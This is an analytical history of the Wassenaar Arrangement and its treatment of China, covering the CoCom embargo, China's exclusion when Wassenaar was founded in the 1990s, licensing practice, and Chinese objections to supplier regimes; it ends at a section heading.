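# China and the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control regime it sees as aimed at it

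## How the Wassenaar Arrangement works and how a neutral list can affect one country

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of 42 states that agree which weapons and dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses) should need a government licence before export. It is named after the Dutch town where its founders met in 1995 and has a small secretariat in Vienna. The United States, Japan, India, Russia and Ukraine are members, as is every EU country except Cyprus. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) does not list China among the members.

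China's absence from the Wassenaar Arrangement seems odd, because China is the world's largest exporter of goods and has belonged since 2004 to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which works in much the same way. Chinese officials often describe such groups as heirs of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with communist states from 1949 to 1994. Wassenaar's members, however, pledged in its founding text that the regime would not target any country. Both positions can be partly right because of how the regime works. The question also matters beyond arms and machine tools, since Beijing could face a similar choice if several states started a joint project to develop or control frontier AI.

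Export control regimes are informal groups of supplier states that agree, without a treaty, what to control and then apply those controls through national law. Four of them matter for China. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) sets conditions for nuclear exports, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) does so for missiles and missile technology. The Australia Group (2026), with 42 countries and the European Union as participants, harmonises controls on exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Of the four, China belongs only to the NSG.

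### The founding text and the lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement's rules are set out in a few pages, the *Initial Elements*, which 33 founding states adopted in July 1996. Their stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms by making members more open with one another about what they sell and more careful about whom they sell it to. The Arrangement is not based on a treaty and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

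Members agree on two control lists. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a chapter that the regime's secretariat wrote for the World Trade Organization, the Munitions List has 22 categories of equipment specially designed for military use. The List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies has more than 1,000 items in nine categories, including electronics, computers, lasers and aerospace propulsion. The dual-use list includes two shorter lists, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List, and members must give each other more information about the items on them. Entries are based on technical properties, such as the output power of a laser or the energy density of a battery cell, and name no country of destination.

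The duty to control listed items is weaker than it sounds. A footnote in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) records that Russia and Ukraine regard the dual-use list as a reference list that helps them choose what to control. France once shared that reservation but had its name removed from the footnote in 2009.

All decisions need consensus, so any one member can block a new list entry, the removal of an old one, or the admission of a new state. The plenary, the yearly meeting of all members, usually takes place in December, after a group of technical experts has worked through proposed changes to the lists.

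### Who decides on a sale

Members make collective decisions by consensus, but under the Initial Elements each member alone decides whether to license a given export, a rule known as national discretion. Under CoCom, one member could veto another's export.

Members must tell each other about export licences they refuse, but one member's refusal does not bind the others. Suppose Japan refuses a licence for an item on the Sensitive List that a Chinese company wants to buy. Japan must inform the other members, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. Italy can still approve an essentially identical sale the following week, which the trade calls undercutting. If Italy does so within three years of the refusal, it must inform the others on the same timetable. For items that are only on the general dual-use list, members report refusals in aggregate twice a year and do not have to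 report undercutting.

At the December 1999 plenary, the United States proposed a "no undercut" rule, which would have barred a member from selling what another had refused to sell. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) cites reports that the Russian and Ukrainian delegates blocked it. According to the same account, only the United States had wanted members to announce sales in advance. Under its existing rules, the arrangement cannot impose an embargo on China or any other country. If Japan refuses a sale, the arrangement can inform Italy of the refusal, but Italy decides how to respond.

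The notices do distinguish between members and non-members, in that they cover only sales to non-members. The wider exchange of information is also about non-members, and the suggested topics include a country's procurement networks, its "projects of concern" and the technology those projects still lack. Members keep all of this confidential, so they can share information about China that China cannot see. The same applies to other non-members, such as Brazil and Israel.

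### Admission and the pledge

Membership is "open, on a global and non-discriminatory basis" to states that meet the criteria. An appendix to the Initial Elements lists them:

- whether the state produces or exports arms or industrial equipment;
- whether it has taken the Wassenaar lists as a reference for its own controls (members added this in 2003);
- whether it adheres to the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and to the policies and control lists of the NSG, the MTCR, the Australia Group and the Zangger Committee, an older group of nuclear exporters;
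- whether its export controls are fully effective.

The third criterion requires adherence to the other groups' lists, not membership in the groups, so a state outside the MTCR could still satisfy it. In its short public description of itself, the Wassenaar Arrangement says an applicant "must" fulfil the criteria. Under the Initial Elements, however, members only take these factors into consideration, among others, and then decide by consensus. A single member could therefore keep out an applicant that met every criterion. The regime also offers no observer status as an alternative to membership.

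In one sentence of its section on purposes, the Arrangement pledges not to target any country or group of countries, and not to get in the way of genuine civilian trade. In the paragraph directly above, members state that they intend to cooperate to keep arms and sensitive dual-use items from military end users when "the behaviour of a state" gives them serious concern. The two are compatible if the pledge only bars members from singling out a state for what it is and leaves them free to respond to its behaviour. The text also supports the objection a sceptic in Beijing would raise, that the members judge the behaviour and a state outside the Arrangement has no part in the judgement.

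### From a list entry to a refused shipment

In December 2025 the plenary revised several entries on lasers, including types common in car making and shipbuilding. The changes did not bind companies until governments wrote them into their own law. In the EU they took effect on 20 November 2026, with a new version of Annex I, the common European list. The European Commission updates the annex, and the European Parliament and the Council each have two months to object. The general threshold for one class of single-mode laser rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The same update contains chip thresholds that EU states had accepted outside the regimes.

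Other governments follow the same steps for their own lists. The UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025) marks each entry that comes from a regime with a code letter, W for Wassenaar. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security copies the changes into the American list. After the 2014 plenary it revised 42 entries, added one and deleted one.

A European firm that wants to sell a 3-kilowatt laser of that class to a factory in China must apply to its national authority. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* explains that the firm must give complete information on the end user, the destination and the end use. The Wassenaar secretariat's chapter for the WTO lists the factors that governments may consider: the destination country, the security situation in its region, the sensitivity of the item, the credentials of the end user and the stated end use.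 Only the sensitivity of the item depends on the list. The other factors concern the buyer and its location, and officials assess them under national policy. If they refuse the application for a reason that bears on the regime's purposes, their government sends a notice of the refusal to Vienna.

A product can also need a licence even if it is not on a list. EU law requires one when the item is meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo, so the requirement depends mostly on the destination's legal status.

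### Where countries acquire names

Licensing case by case is slow, so governments sort destinations in advance. This sorting can make a country a target even though no Wassenaar document mentions it.

The American version is a set of tables, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A lists favoured countries, in columns that mostly follow the regimes. Column A:1 lists the Wassenaar members except Malta, Russia and Ukraine. Column A:4 is named after the NSG and lists its members except China, Russia and Belarus. Group D lists countries of concern under five headings: national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, missile technology, and arms embargo. China is marked under every heading except nuclear, which was already blank for China in the bureau's 2011 edition of the table.

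Until May 2015, column A:1 listed the members of CoCom, which had by then been defunct for 21 years, rather than those of Wassenaar. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) replaced them with members of the successor regime and also wrote new Wassenaar entries into American law. The old list supports the argument that Wassenaar is CoCom under another name, but less than it seems to, because it was in American regulations, not the Arrangement's documents, and officials had long worked around it. One Bureau rule from the years of the old column required a licence for certain items to every destination except A:1, a set of cooperating countries and eleven further states, among them Poland, Hungary and Romania, which had once been targets of CoCom's embargo. The rule covered China without naming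 it, because China was not among the exceptions.

The EU reaches a similar result with a standing permission called EU001. It covers nearly all of Annex I for shipments to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland with Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the *Union General Export Authorisation guidance* from Ireland's Department of Enterprise. An exporter can send the 3-kilowatt laser to Ohio with a customs declaration and a notice of first use, unless EU001 excludes its list entry. Sending it to Guangdong under the same entry requires a licence that an official may refuse.

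Regime membership helps a country get onto such lists but does not decide whether it is included. *Regulation (EU) 2020/2171 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) added Britain, citing its treaties and its membership of the regimes. But EU001 covers only eight of the 16 Wassenaar members outside the EU, and it also covers Iceland, which is not a Wassenaar member. A comparison of five countries shows how loose the link is.

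| Country | Wassenaar member | US column A:1 | US group D marks (of five) | EU001 destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | 0 | No |
| Russia | Yes | No | 5 | No |
| Brazil | No | No | 0 | No |
| China | No | No | 4 | No |

Brazil, like China, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but has no mark in US country group D, while Russia is a member and has every mark in the group. Governments also change how they treat particular countries without a Wassenaar decision. The EU removed Russia from its general export authorisations in 2022 because of the attack on Ukraine. The US lifted Cambodia's arms embargo mark after a trade agreement but kept its national security mark, according to Mondaq's *Bureau Of Industry And Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia* (2026). In June 2026 Britain extended its open licence to South Korea and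 to three countries outside Wassenaar, Singapore, Chile and Uruguay. It based the decision on its own past licensing decisions, according to the National Law Review's *The UK’s New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licene* (2026).

### What "aimed at China" can mean

The charge that Wassenaar is aimed at China is really three charges, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

The regime's text does not single out China. No list entry or paragraph of the Initial Elements names it, and the Initial Elements include a pledge that the arrangement will not be directed against any state or group of states. The clause on a state's behaviour allows members to act against a particular country, but it could apply to any country.

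The claim may instead be about what the members intended, which the pledge does little to settle. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States wanted from the outset to target Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea by name. Most of the other negotiating states preferred a general objective of security and stability, so the text is neutral. American officials nevertheless noted that all participants had national policies against arms exports to those four states, and they meant to insist on such policies from new members. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023), which calls Wassenaar more geopolitically neutral than CoCom, also mentions common understandings about the same four. A regime with a neutral text can therefore have targets in practice. China was not one of the four, and showing that members had it in mind requires evidence from their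 own statements and conduct. One also has to specify which members, because 42 governments that include the United States and Russia are unlikely to share a single intention towards China.

The last version is that Chinese buyers meet more licence requirements, delays and refusals than others do, whatever anyone intended. The country tables show that this is true of licence requirements for many items. How often refusals follow is harder to establish because the notices in Vienna are secret, though the European Commission reports the number, value and destination of refusals in the EU each year. The effect can occur without a hostile motive, since any control on machinery will affect a country that buys a great deal of advanced machinery. Membership might not remove it. A seat would give China a veto over new entries and access to the notices, but no member is entitled to another member's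 goods, and the American table already omits China from the column for a regime to which it belongs.

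## The embargo on China under CoCom, 1949 to 1994

Chinese officials who call Wassenaar the heir of CoCom are referring to a real embargo. CoCom's members restricted sales to China from the Korean War until the committee closed in March 1994, though the strictness of the controls varied greatly. They were tighter than the controls on the Soviet Union in the 1950s but looser by the 1980s.

### An embargo without a treaty

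CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, grew out of talks between the United States, Britain and France after the Second World War. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment traced its history in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). The founders agreed on the framework in November 1949, and the committee began work in January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Eight more countries, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953. Spain and Australia joined later, bringing the total to 17.

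CoCom's members signed no treaty and may never have written their understanding down. Each agreed to follow licensing rules that all had accepted. They kept the proceedings secret, and some European governments might have had to withdraw if the embargo had become a public issue at home.

American money held the group together at first. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act, a US law, provided for ending aid to countries that sold restricted goods to communist states. The United States never cut off aid under the act, and by 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

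### The lists and the veto

CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. Members seldom argued about the first two. The industrial list held the dual-use items, such as computers and jet engines, and had three parts:

- List I: items under embargo, which members could sell only with the committee's permission;
- List II: items that members could sell up to a set quantity;
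- List III: items that members could sell freely if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

CoCom never published its lists. According to one estimate, pieced together from national lists and private interviews, the embargo list had 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952 and 149 in March 1976.

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed an exception. Its government took the case to Paris, where delegates met once a week. They looked at the item's technical specifications, the buyer, the stated use and whether the buyer could get the same thing from a country outside CoCom. Approval had to be unanimous, so a single objection stopped the sale. The Congressional Research Service describes this "consensus" as a veto that the United States was the member most likely to use. In 1977, for example, members considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the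 United States objected to 30 of the 31.

The refusal rate of about 3 percent understates how strict the system was. Governments kept many difficult cases away from the committee and settled them with one another at a high level, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China. Delay could also have the same effect as a refusal. The rules called for a decision within 18 days, with extensions, and according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the United States exceeded the time limit most often. A government could declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead against the committee's decision, but members did so only about 12 times in CoCom's first 30 years.

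### The China committee and the first differential

The United States cut off nearly all its exports to China in December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War. In September 1952 it persuaded its allies to set up a separate China Committee, known as ChinCom, to run their controls on China and North Korea. These controls were stricter than those on the Soviet Union and its European allies. The gap became known as the "China differential".

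The CIA's *International China Embargo List*, a copy of ChinCom's list as it stood on 30 November 1953, shows how controls on China came to be stricter than those on the Soviet Union. The members banned the export to China of everything on Lists I, II and III, and added a China Special List. A British firm could therefore ship a List II machine to Moscow within the quota but could not ship it to Shanghai at all.

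Some of the extra items had little obvious military value. Japan asked for relief on eleven of them and pressed hardest on wooden fishing boats and spare parts for motor vehicles, according to the CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations*. The report also estimated that ending the differential would raise Western exports only very slightly. Another CIA review, *Individual Items on Chincom Differential Trade Control Lists*, judged items by whether getting round the controls imposed a significant economic cost. Officials evidently assumed that China could get round them, and the simplest way would have been to buy through the Soviet bloc. Although the differential was strict on paper, American officials seem to have thought that it made some goods more expensive for China rather than unobtainable.

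Pressure to end the China differential, under which trade with China was controlled more strictly than trade with the Soviet bloc, came from inside the group. Britain had recognised the People's Republic in January 1950 to protect its commercial interests and traded with it through Hong Kong. On 7 May 1957 France proposed in ChinCom, the committee that ran the China controls, to phase out the differential within six months to a year, according to an American paper in the CIA's files. The United States responded to the same pressure with a counter-proposal to drop many items but keep a differential. Fifteen governments were applying the China controls at the time (Hansard, the record of Britain's parliamentary debates, 20 May 1957), and they did not reach agreement in the talks. On 30 May the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that Britain would in future use the same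 lists for China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard, 1957).

Any member could veto another's request for an exception, but none could make Britain keep applying a list it no longer accepted, because CoCom's decisions had no legal force. Britain still remained part of the embargo. Hansard shows that in July the China Committee was still discussing quotas for 25 items that members could sell to China only in limited amounts. The other members gave up the differential that year, while the United States kept its own total embargo until April 1971.

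### A second differential and the trade in computers

*Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) uses Japanese, American, British and Chinese archives to show that CoCom introduced a second China differential in 1969, although many accounts of the differential stop at 1957. Members stopped processing licences to export 42 items to China, while simplifying the procedure for the Soviet Union, in order to slow China's nuclear weapons programme.

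Computers were the hardest case. At a CoCom meeting in November 1968, the American delegation argued that no computer on the control list should go to China, because it could help improve warheads and missile accuracy. Britain wanted to lift controls on computers not meant for weapons or space work, and Japan had already told the State Department that it would not accept tighter computer controls on China. Both countries had young computer industries that needed customers. After President Nixon opened relations with Beijing, the allies' view gained support. In January 1972 the members accepted a Japanese proposal to formally abolish ChinCom, which had long been dormant. By March 1975 they had removed 41 of the 42 items from the second differential, leaving only computers.

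One French sale shows how the veto affected a Chinese buyer. In 1974 the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American computer maker, agreed to sell China a large Cyber computer for $6.7 million to process seismic data from offshore oil exploration. The company applied for an American licence in May 1975, but Washington left the application undecided. American officials wanted safeguards against military use, and China would not accept inspections. The two sides eventually agreed that a company technician would stay on site for 18 months. In October 1976 the United States licensed the sale and withdrew its objection to the French request in CoCom. The computer reached China in September 1979, five years after the contract.

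Other members also used the procedure, sometimes for reasons other than security. In 1978 the United States asked CoCom to approve an IBM computer for a factory in Shenyang. Japan objected that IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine, so Japan should apply. The United States withdrew its request, Japan submitted its own, and CoCom approved it. Members also broke the rules. Gong reports that in 1972 French exporters used a Swiss subsidiary to sell China an instrument for tracking missiles.

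### Better terms than the Soviet Union

Under Presidents Ford and Carter, American policy was at first to treat China and the Soviet Union alike. When Deng Xiaoping complained about the restrictions in December 1975, Henry Kissinger replied that the United States would not sell computers capable of ten million operations a second to either country. Carter abandoned this policy in 1979 as relations with Moscow worsened. That August, Vice President Walter Mondale told Chinese leaders that Washington would ease controls on several kinds of advanced technology.

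Some allies disliked the idea of favouring China inside CoCom. West German officials feared that the committee might fall apart if it stopped treating all communist countries equally. The general feeling in Paris was that special treatment would make a mockery of the security interests CoCom existed to protect. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 weakened these objections. The United States put a formal proposal to CoCom in March 1980, and Norway and the Netherlands quickly supported it. France wanted more discussion and asked Washington to release three French sales to China that American reservations had held up. By May the members broadly agreed to treat China more favourably than the Soviet bloc, a policy that became known as the "China tilt".

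American rules then loosened in stages, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987). In 1981 the Reagan administration decided to look favourably on exports to China at technical levels twice those it allowed for the Soviet Union, though officials never made very clear what "twice" meant. In 1983 it moved China into the same country group as Britain, France, India and Yugoslavia. In late 1985 CoCom itself revised its rules on China. Members no longer had to refer a wide range of sales to Paris for review, and in the United States the Commerce Department could approve them alone. From early 1986 this "green zone" covered certain items in 27 categories, among them lasers, robots, computers and equipment for making semiconductors.

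The value of the licences that the United States approved for China rose from $374 million in 1980 to almost $5.5 billion in 1985, then fell to about $3.4 billion in 1986. These figures overstate the trade because many approved sales never took place, and the licences approved in 1985 were worth more than all American exports to China that year. The change in what China could buy is better evidence of how far the controls were eased. In 1968 the United States opposed selling China any computer on the list. In May 1982, according to Gong, Washington and Tokyo agreed to approve the sale of two large computers, from IBM and Hitachi, that were powerful enough to help with nuclear development.

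China was the only country in its new American export control group whose purchases still needed CoCom review, and approvals for more advanced goods were slow. In December 1986, American officials took more than 200 days on average to decide applications for exports to China that had to go to other departments or to CoCom in Paris, much longer than for similar exports elsewhere. A month later, more than 800 China applications had been waiting for over 60 days, almost a fifth of them with CoCom.

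### The freeze of 1989 and the end of CoCom

After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, CoCom's members relaxed no further controls specifically for China, according to the House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, part of a congressional inquiry into technology transfers to China. The report mentions no withdrawal of concessions that CoCom had already made. The United States added its own sanctions. Congress barred Chinese rockets from launching American-made commercial satellites unless the president found that a launch was in the national interest, and presidents made 13 such findings over the following decade.

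Meanwhile CoCom was relaxing its controls on its original adversaries. In June 1990, after the fall of the Berlin Wall, members removed 30 items from the industrial list and loosened controls on 12 more. China presumably benefited too, because delisted items no longer needed CoCom's approval for any destination. But in December 1991 members also adopted criteria for removing countries from the list of proscribed destinations, and Hungary came off in May 1992. China and Russia were still on that list when CoCom closed. The freeze probably hurt China's position relative to Eastern Europe more than its existing access to technology.

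In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed replacing CoCom with a broader body. The members agreed that November, reasoning that the Cold War was over, and CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Its successor was not ready, so the members kept the control lists and each applied them at its own discretion. The Congressional Research Service dates the move to national discretion to January 1994, while the House Select Committee places it after the dissolution. By either account, members had lost their veto over one another's sales to China by April 1994.

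### How far China was the target

China was an explicit target of CoCom, whose members named it as a proscribed destination and never removed it. From 1952 to 1957, and again from 1969, their rules were also harsher on China than on the Soviet Union. Wassenaar's documents contain nothing comparable, but a Chinese official who remembers either period has good reason to distrust a list drawn up by many of the same governments.

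De Salazar Serantes (2024), in *Multilateral export controls*, describes the purpose of CoCom's founders as a coordinated embargo against the Soviet Union. China was not the reason for CoCom, though the proclamation of the People's Republic in 1949 added urgency to talks that had already begun. The members also disagreed over policy towards China. The United States pressed for most of the restrictions, while Britain, France and Japan worked for years to loosen them. Chinese leaders knew of this disagreement. When Deng met British leaders in May 1974, he praised Britain as "more enlightened" about trade than some other countries.

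The largest omission in a history that runs straight from the Korean War embargo to the present is the 1980s. For most of that decade, CoCom's members gave China technology that they withheld from the Soviet Union. A Chinese sceptic can point out that the members eased the rules largely because China was useful against Moscow, that they stopped easing them when they disapproved of what its government did at home, and that China had no vote on either decision.

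## Wassenaar is founded without China, 1993 to 2003

When CoCom closed in March 1994, its 17 members had agreed to replace it but had not decided who should belong to the replacement. Settling that took another year and a half, mostly because of Russia. China, which CoCom had also embargoed, was not admitted. American officials cited China's arms sales to Iran and Pakistan. They had raised a similar objection to Russia before agreeing to admit it.

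### A regime that needed the sellers

The case for a new regime rested partly on how Iraq had armed itself before the Gulf War. Reinsch (2000), the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, described this buildup to the US Senate in his testimony, *The Wassenaar Arrangement*. Iraq bought weapons, chiefly from Russia and France, and industrial equipment from around the world. CoCom restricted neither kind of sale because it controlled exports only to communist countries.

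A group of American allies could not by itself prevent another arms buildup like Iraq's, since Russia was one of the main sellers. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Clinton administration first intended the new regime to include the countries CoCom had embargoed. China was one of them, so the plan allowed for Chinese membership in principle.

According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history, CoCom's members met in The Hague in November 1993 and gave the planned arrangement the working name "New Forum". In March 1994 they brought in six countries that had cooperated with CoCom without belonging to it: Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland. Working groups then drafted the rules, control lists and administrative arrangements. Meanwhile, governments used the CoCom lists they had kept as a basis for controls on exports to all countries.

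### How Russia got in

At a summit in Moscow in January 1994, Russian foreign minister Andrei Kozyrev and US secretary of state Warren Christopher issued a joint statement that welcomed the plan and recorded Russia's wish to join. That spring, State Department officials said they would oppose Russian membership as long as Russia sold weapons to Iran. Russia's decision to sell Iran nuclear power reactors made agreement even harder.

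By early 1995 the talks were stuck because the United States would not let Russia take part in founding the regime, and other CoCom members would not start it without Russia. A meeting in June 1995 between Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, broke the deadlock. Russia agreed not to sign new arms contracts with Iran or sell it equipment for reprocessing nuclear fuel, which can yield plutonium for weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreement did not cover existing arms contracts or the reactors.

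In September 1995 Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia joined the talks, and in December the 28 governments announced the Wassenaar Arrangement. Argentina, Romania and South Korea joined at the first plenary, in Vienna in April 1996. Members could not agree on every point and suspended the meeting until July, when Bulgaria and Ukraine also took part. The new lists and the exchange of information took effect on 1 November 1996.

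### Why the founders did not invite China

Clinton administration officials said that the founders had not invited China because the United States and its allies were concerned about Chinese weapons exports to Iran and Pakistan, and because China did not meet other membership criteria. The Congressional Research Service bases this account partly on testimony by Thomas McNamara, an assistant secretary of state, on 21 September 1995, nine days after the meeting that admitted Russia. The account does not record whether China had asked to join, and its description of the allies' concerns comes only from American officials.

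Arms sales to Iran had been the main objection to Russia too. Russia overcame it with a promise, and could bargain because other founders would not go ahead without Russia. The Congressional Research Service mentions no government that refused to go ahead without China. The allies also favoured Russia because they wanted to help reform there and in Eastern Europe rather than hold back those economies, according to John Holum, the State Department's senior adviser on arms control. He spoke at the April 2000 hearing where Reinsch testified, recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls* (2000).

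At the same hearing Holum said that China was "certainly not qualified now". The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, went through the criteria. China lacked adequate export controls, did not adhere to the existing non-proliferation regimes and did not have responsible policies towards the so-called rogue states. Holum agreed but called the record mixed. In 1994 China had promised not to transfer MTCR-class missiles to anyone, and as far as officials could tell it had kept the promise. In 1996 it had promised not to assist nuclear facilities without international safeguards. Apart from a couple of projects that were winding down, it no longer cooperated with Iran's nuclear programme, whereas Russia still did.

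Russia, meanwhile, was a member. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, quotes Russia's representative to Wassenaar as saying that his government considered Iran a "normal country" for export control purposes. Members considered a state's policy towards Iran when deciding whether to admit it, but Wassenaar had no sanction for a member whose policy later diverged, so in practice the condition was stricter for states outside the regime than for those inside it.

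This unequal treatment does not show that Washington meant to keep China out for good. Reinsch recommended that the United States keep trying to bring China into Wassenaar and similar regimes, and Holum argued that weapons would keep spreading unless China took part in the control regimes. In 1999 American officials held two training sessions for the Chinese ministry that administered export controls. By Reinsch's estimate, the ministry sent nearly its whole staff, a week at a time. Both men were defending engagement with China before sceptical senators, so they had reason to stress progress, but the training was a practical step towards meeting one of the criteria that China failed.

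Others at the hearing did not want China to join. Thompson said its membership was "not even on the distant horizon". Frank Gaffney, then head of the Center for Security Policy, a Washington think tank, wanted export controls to focus on China and Russia and argued that admitting such countries to the regimes guaranteed failure. Beijing's own interest in joining is less clear. Holum said that China had told the United States it would consider joining the MTCR and had sent a long list of serious questions about it. He did not mention a similar Chinese approach to Wassenaar in that exchange.

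### Allies that saw a market

American officials also faced allies who saw China differently. Reinsch told the Senate that the other members had consistently made clear that China was not a target of the regime, and that many wanted it to join. For the most advanced economies among them, he said, China was an "important market, not a threat".

He took his examples from machine tools and chip-making equipment. The United States had recently approved the sale to China of two five-axis machine tools, which can cut complicated shapes such as turbine blades. Other members had approved more than 20. American diplomats repeatedly asked European governments to refuse such sales, with little success. Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, the other major producers of chip-making equipment, told Washington that they would sell to China even if the United States did not. Japan approved a joint venture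 for Project 909, a Chinese state programme to build modern chip factories, with the most advanced equipment available. The United States was then still debating whether to let its own companies apply for a licence.

American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure*, a column by a writer from the machine-tool makers' trade association, gives a similar picture. It says that in the mid to late 1990s Washington refused nearly half of the applications to sell machine tools to Chinese users, while almost all European applications succeeded. The column blames officials who wrongly believed that Wassenaar gave them allied support for denying technology to China. Neither source was neutral, since the column favored looser controls and Reinsch was answering senators who wanted tighter ones. The General Accounting Office, which had less at stake, visited China to investigate.

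### The 2002 audit of chip-making equipment

Senator Thompson asked GAO to find out how China was acquiring modern chip technology and whether Wassenaar had made any difference. Its staff interviewed more than 170 people, visited factories and research institutes in China, and analysed data from the Wassenaar secretariat in Vienna. GAO concluded that the Arrangement "has not affected" China's ability to obtain chip-making equipment, mainly because the United States was the only member concerned about such purchases.

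Engineers measure progress in chip-making by the size of a chip's smallest features, since smaller features allow more components. In 1986 Chinese factories could make features of 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), while American factories could make features of 1 micron. By 2001 or 2002 the figures were 0.18 and 0.13 microns, so China's best factories were a generation or less behind. Foreign companies had brought in much of the technology through joint ventures and their own factories.

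China might have caught up even faster without the controls, so the licensing record is better evidence of their effect than the narrowing gap. Wassenaar's list required suppliers to apply for a licence to sell equipment that could make features smaller than about 0.5 micron, but their governments usually approved sales to Chinese buyers. European, Japanese and American authorities were all licensing sales to China of equipment at least two generations beyond that threshold.

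Members also knew little about one another's sales. They had not agreed to report exports of 97 percent of the electronics items on the list. The only chip-making equipment whose exports they had agreed to report was a type of machine that deposits thin crystal layers from a gas and can make special chips for missiles and satellites. In May 1998 the United States refused to let Emcore, an American company, sell one of these machines to the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute, because it feared military use. Aixtron, a German company, then sold the institute equivalent equipment. The United States formally protested to the German government, but Wassenaar's rules did not forbid the sale.

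At another institute, in Beijing, the auditors photographed two gases in use. The United States had refused to sell the institute these gases on national security grounds, and an official there said they came from European and Japanese suppliers. GAO did not verify this, and noted that the Commerce Department had charged a company with illegally exporting the same chemicals to China.

The United States worried that a modern chip industry would give China's armed forces a supply of chips that foreigners could not cut off. The processor in the new American F-22 fighter had 0.8-micron features, several generations behind what Chinese factories could make. But defence experts told the auditors that China had trouble combining good components into weapons that worked reliably. Other members could therefore accept that the chips had military uses and still doubt that selling chipmaking equipment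 to China would be destabilising.

GAO also found that the United States in practice tried to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the state of the art. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State denied that this was the goal of U.S. policy. GAO replied that a senior export control official had described the practice in 2001 and confirmed it in 2002, and that the Commerce Department's own comments on the draft said it limited "certain exports" to China to that level. This is good evidence that one member of Wassenaar had China specifically in mind, but not that Wassenaar as a whole did, because the United States pursued the aim through its own licensing and could not persuade the other producers to follow. Even the American effort was half-hearted, since Washington approved most applications to sell chip-making equipment to China.

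### China's case against supplier groups

Chinese officials objected to the regimes on principle, regardless of how they affected particular purchases. Zhao (2013), in *Mapping China's Place in Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, recounts that China agreed to follow the MTCR's rules in the early 1990s, under pressure and sanctions from the United States, but continued to criticise the regimes as discriminatory and as promoting double standards. In November 1995, a month before the founders announced Wassenaar, the Chinese government published its first white paper on arms control. In it, the government highlighted its commitments to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and to the inspection agreements of the International Atomic Energy Agency. China had joined these on the basis of published texts, and other states had accepted obligations under them too.

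Sha Zukang, the director-general for arms control at China's foreign ministry, made the fullest version of the argument in May 2000, writing about the Australia Group in a publication of the organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention, which China ratified in 1997, bans chemical weapons and has its own rules on trade in chemicals. The Australia Group's members apply further controls that they agree among themselves. Sha argued that two parallel systems therefore governed the same trade, and that conflicts between them caused disputes over normal sales and gave the convention's parties unequal rights in practice. He wrote that this undercut the convention's authority and discouraged other countries from joining it.

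An Australia Group member can refuse to sell a corrosion-resistant reactor vessel to a country that, like itself, has renounced chemical weapons and opened its plants to inspectors. The usual defense is that the Chemical Weapons Convention also obliges its parties not to help anyone make chemical weapons, and that export controls are how a government meets this duty. Zhao describes the group's common lists in those terms. Sha thought the treaty system to which both countries belonged should judge whether a buyer was trustworthy, while the Australia Group's members thought the government whose companies made the equipment should decide.

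Sha's complaint about unequal rights also applies to Wassenaar, since members wrote the list and non-members faced the controls based on it. China could make that complaint without showing that anyone had singled it out, and so could India, Brazil or any other non-member. Sha's argument about undercutting a convention's authority does not apply, because no general treaty governed trade in machine tools, lasers or chip-making equipment in 2000.

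Statements by Chinese officials about Wassenaar are hard to find for these years. Zhao, who discusses China's attitude to each regime, quotes none on Wassenaar from before 2004. China's new export rules of 2002 for missile, chemical and biological items followed the guidelines and lists of the other regimes, and Zhao does not mention Wassenaar's list among the models. Perhaps Beijing did not expect an invitation, or perhaps it had little to protest about because Wassenaar members were selling it modern chip-making equipment. Chinese officials later called Wassenaar the heir of CoCom, but they may not yet have seen it that way in the 1990s.

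### What passed from CoCom to Wassenaar

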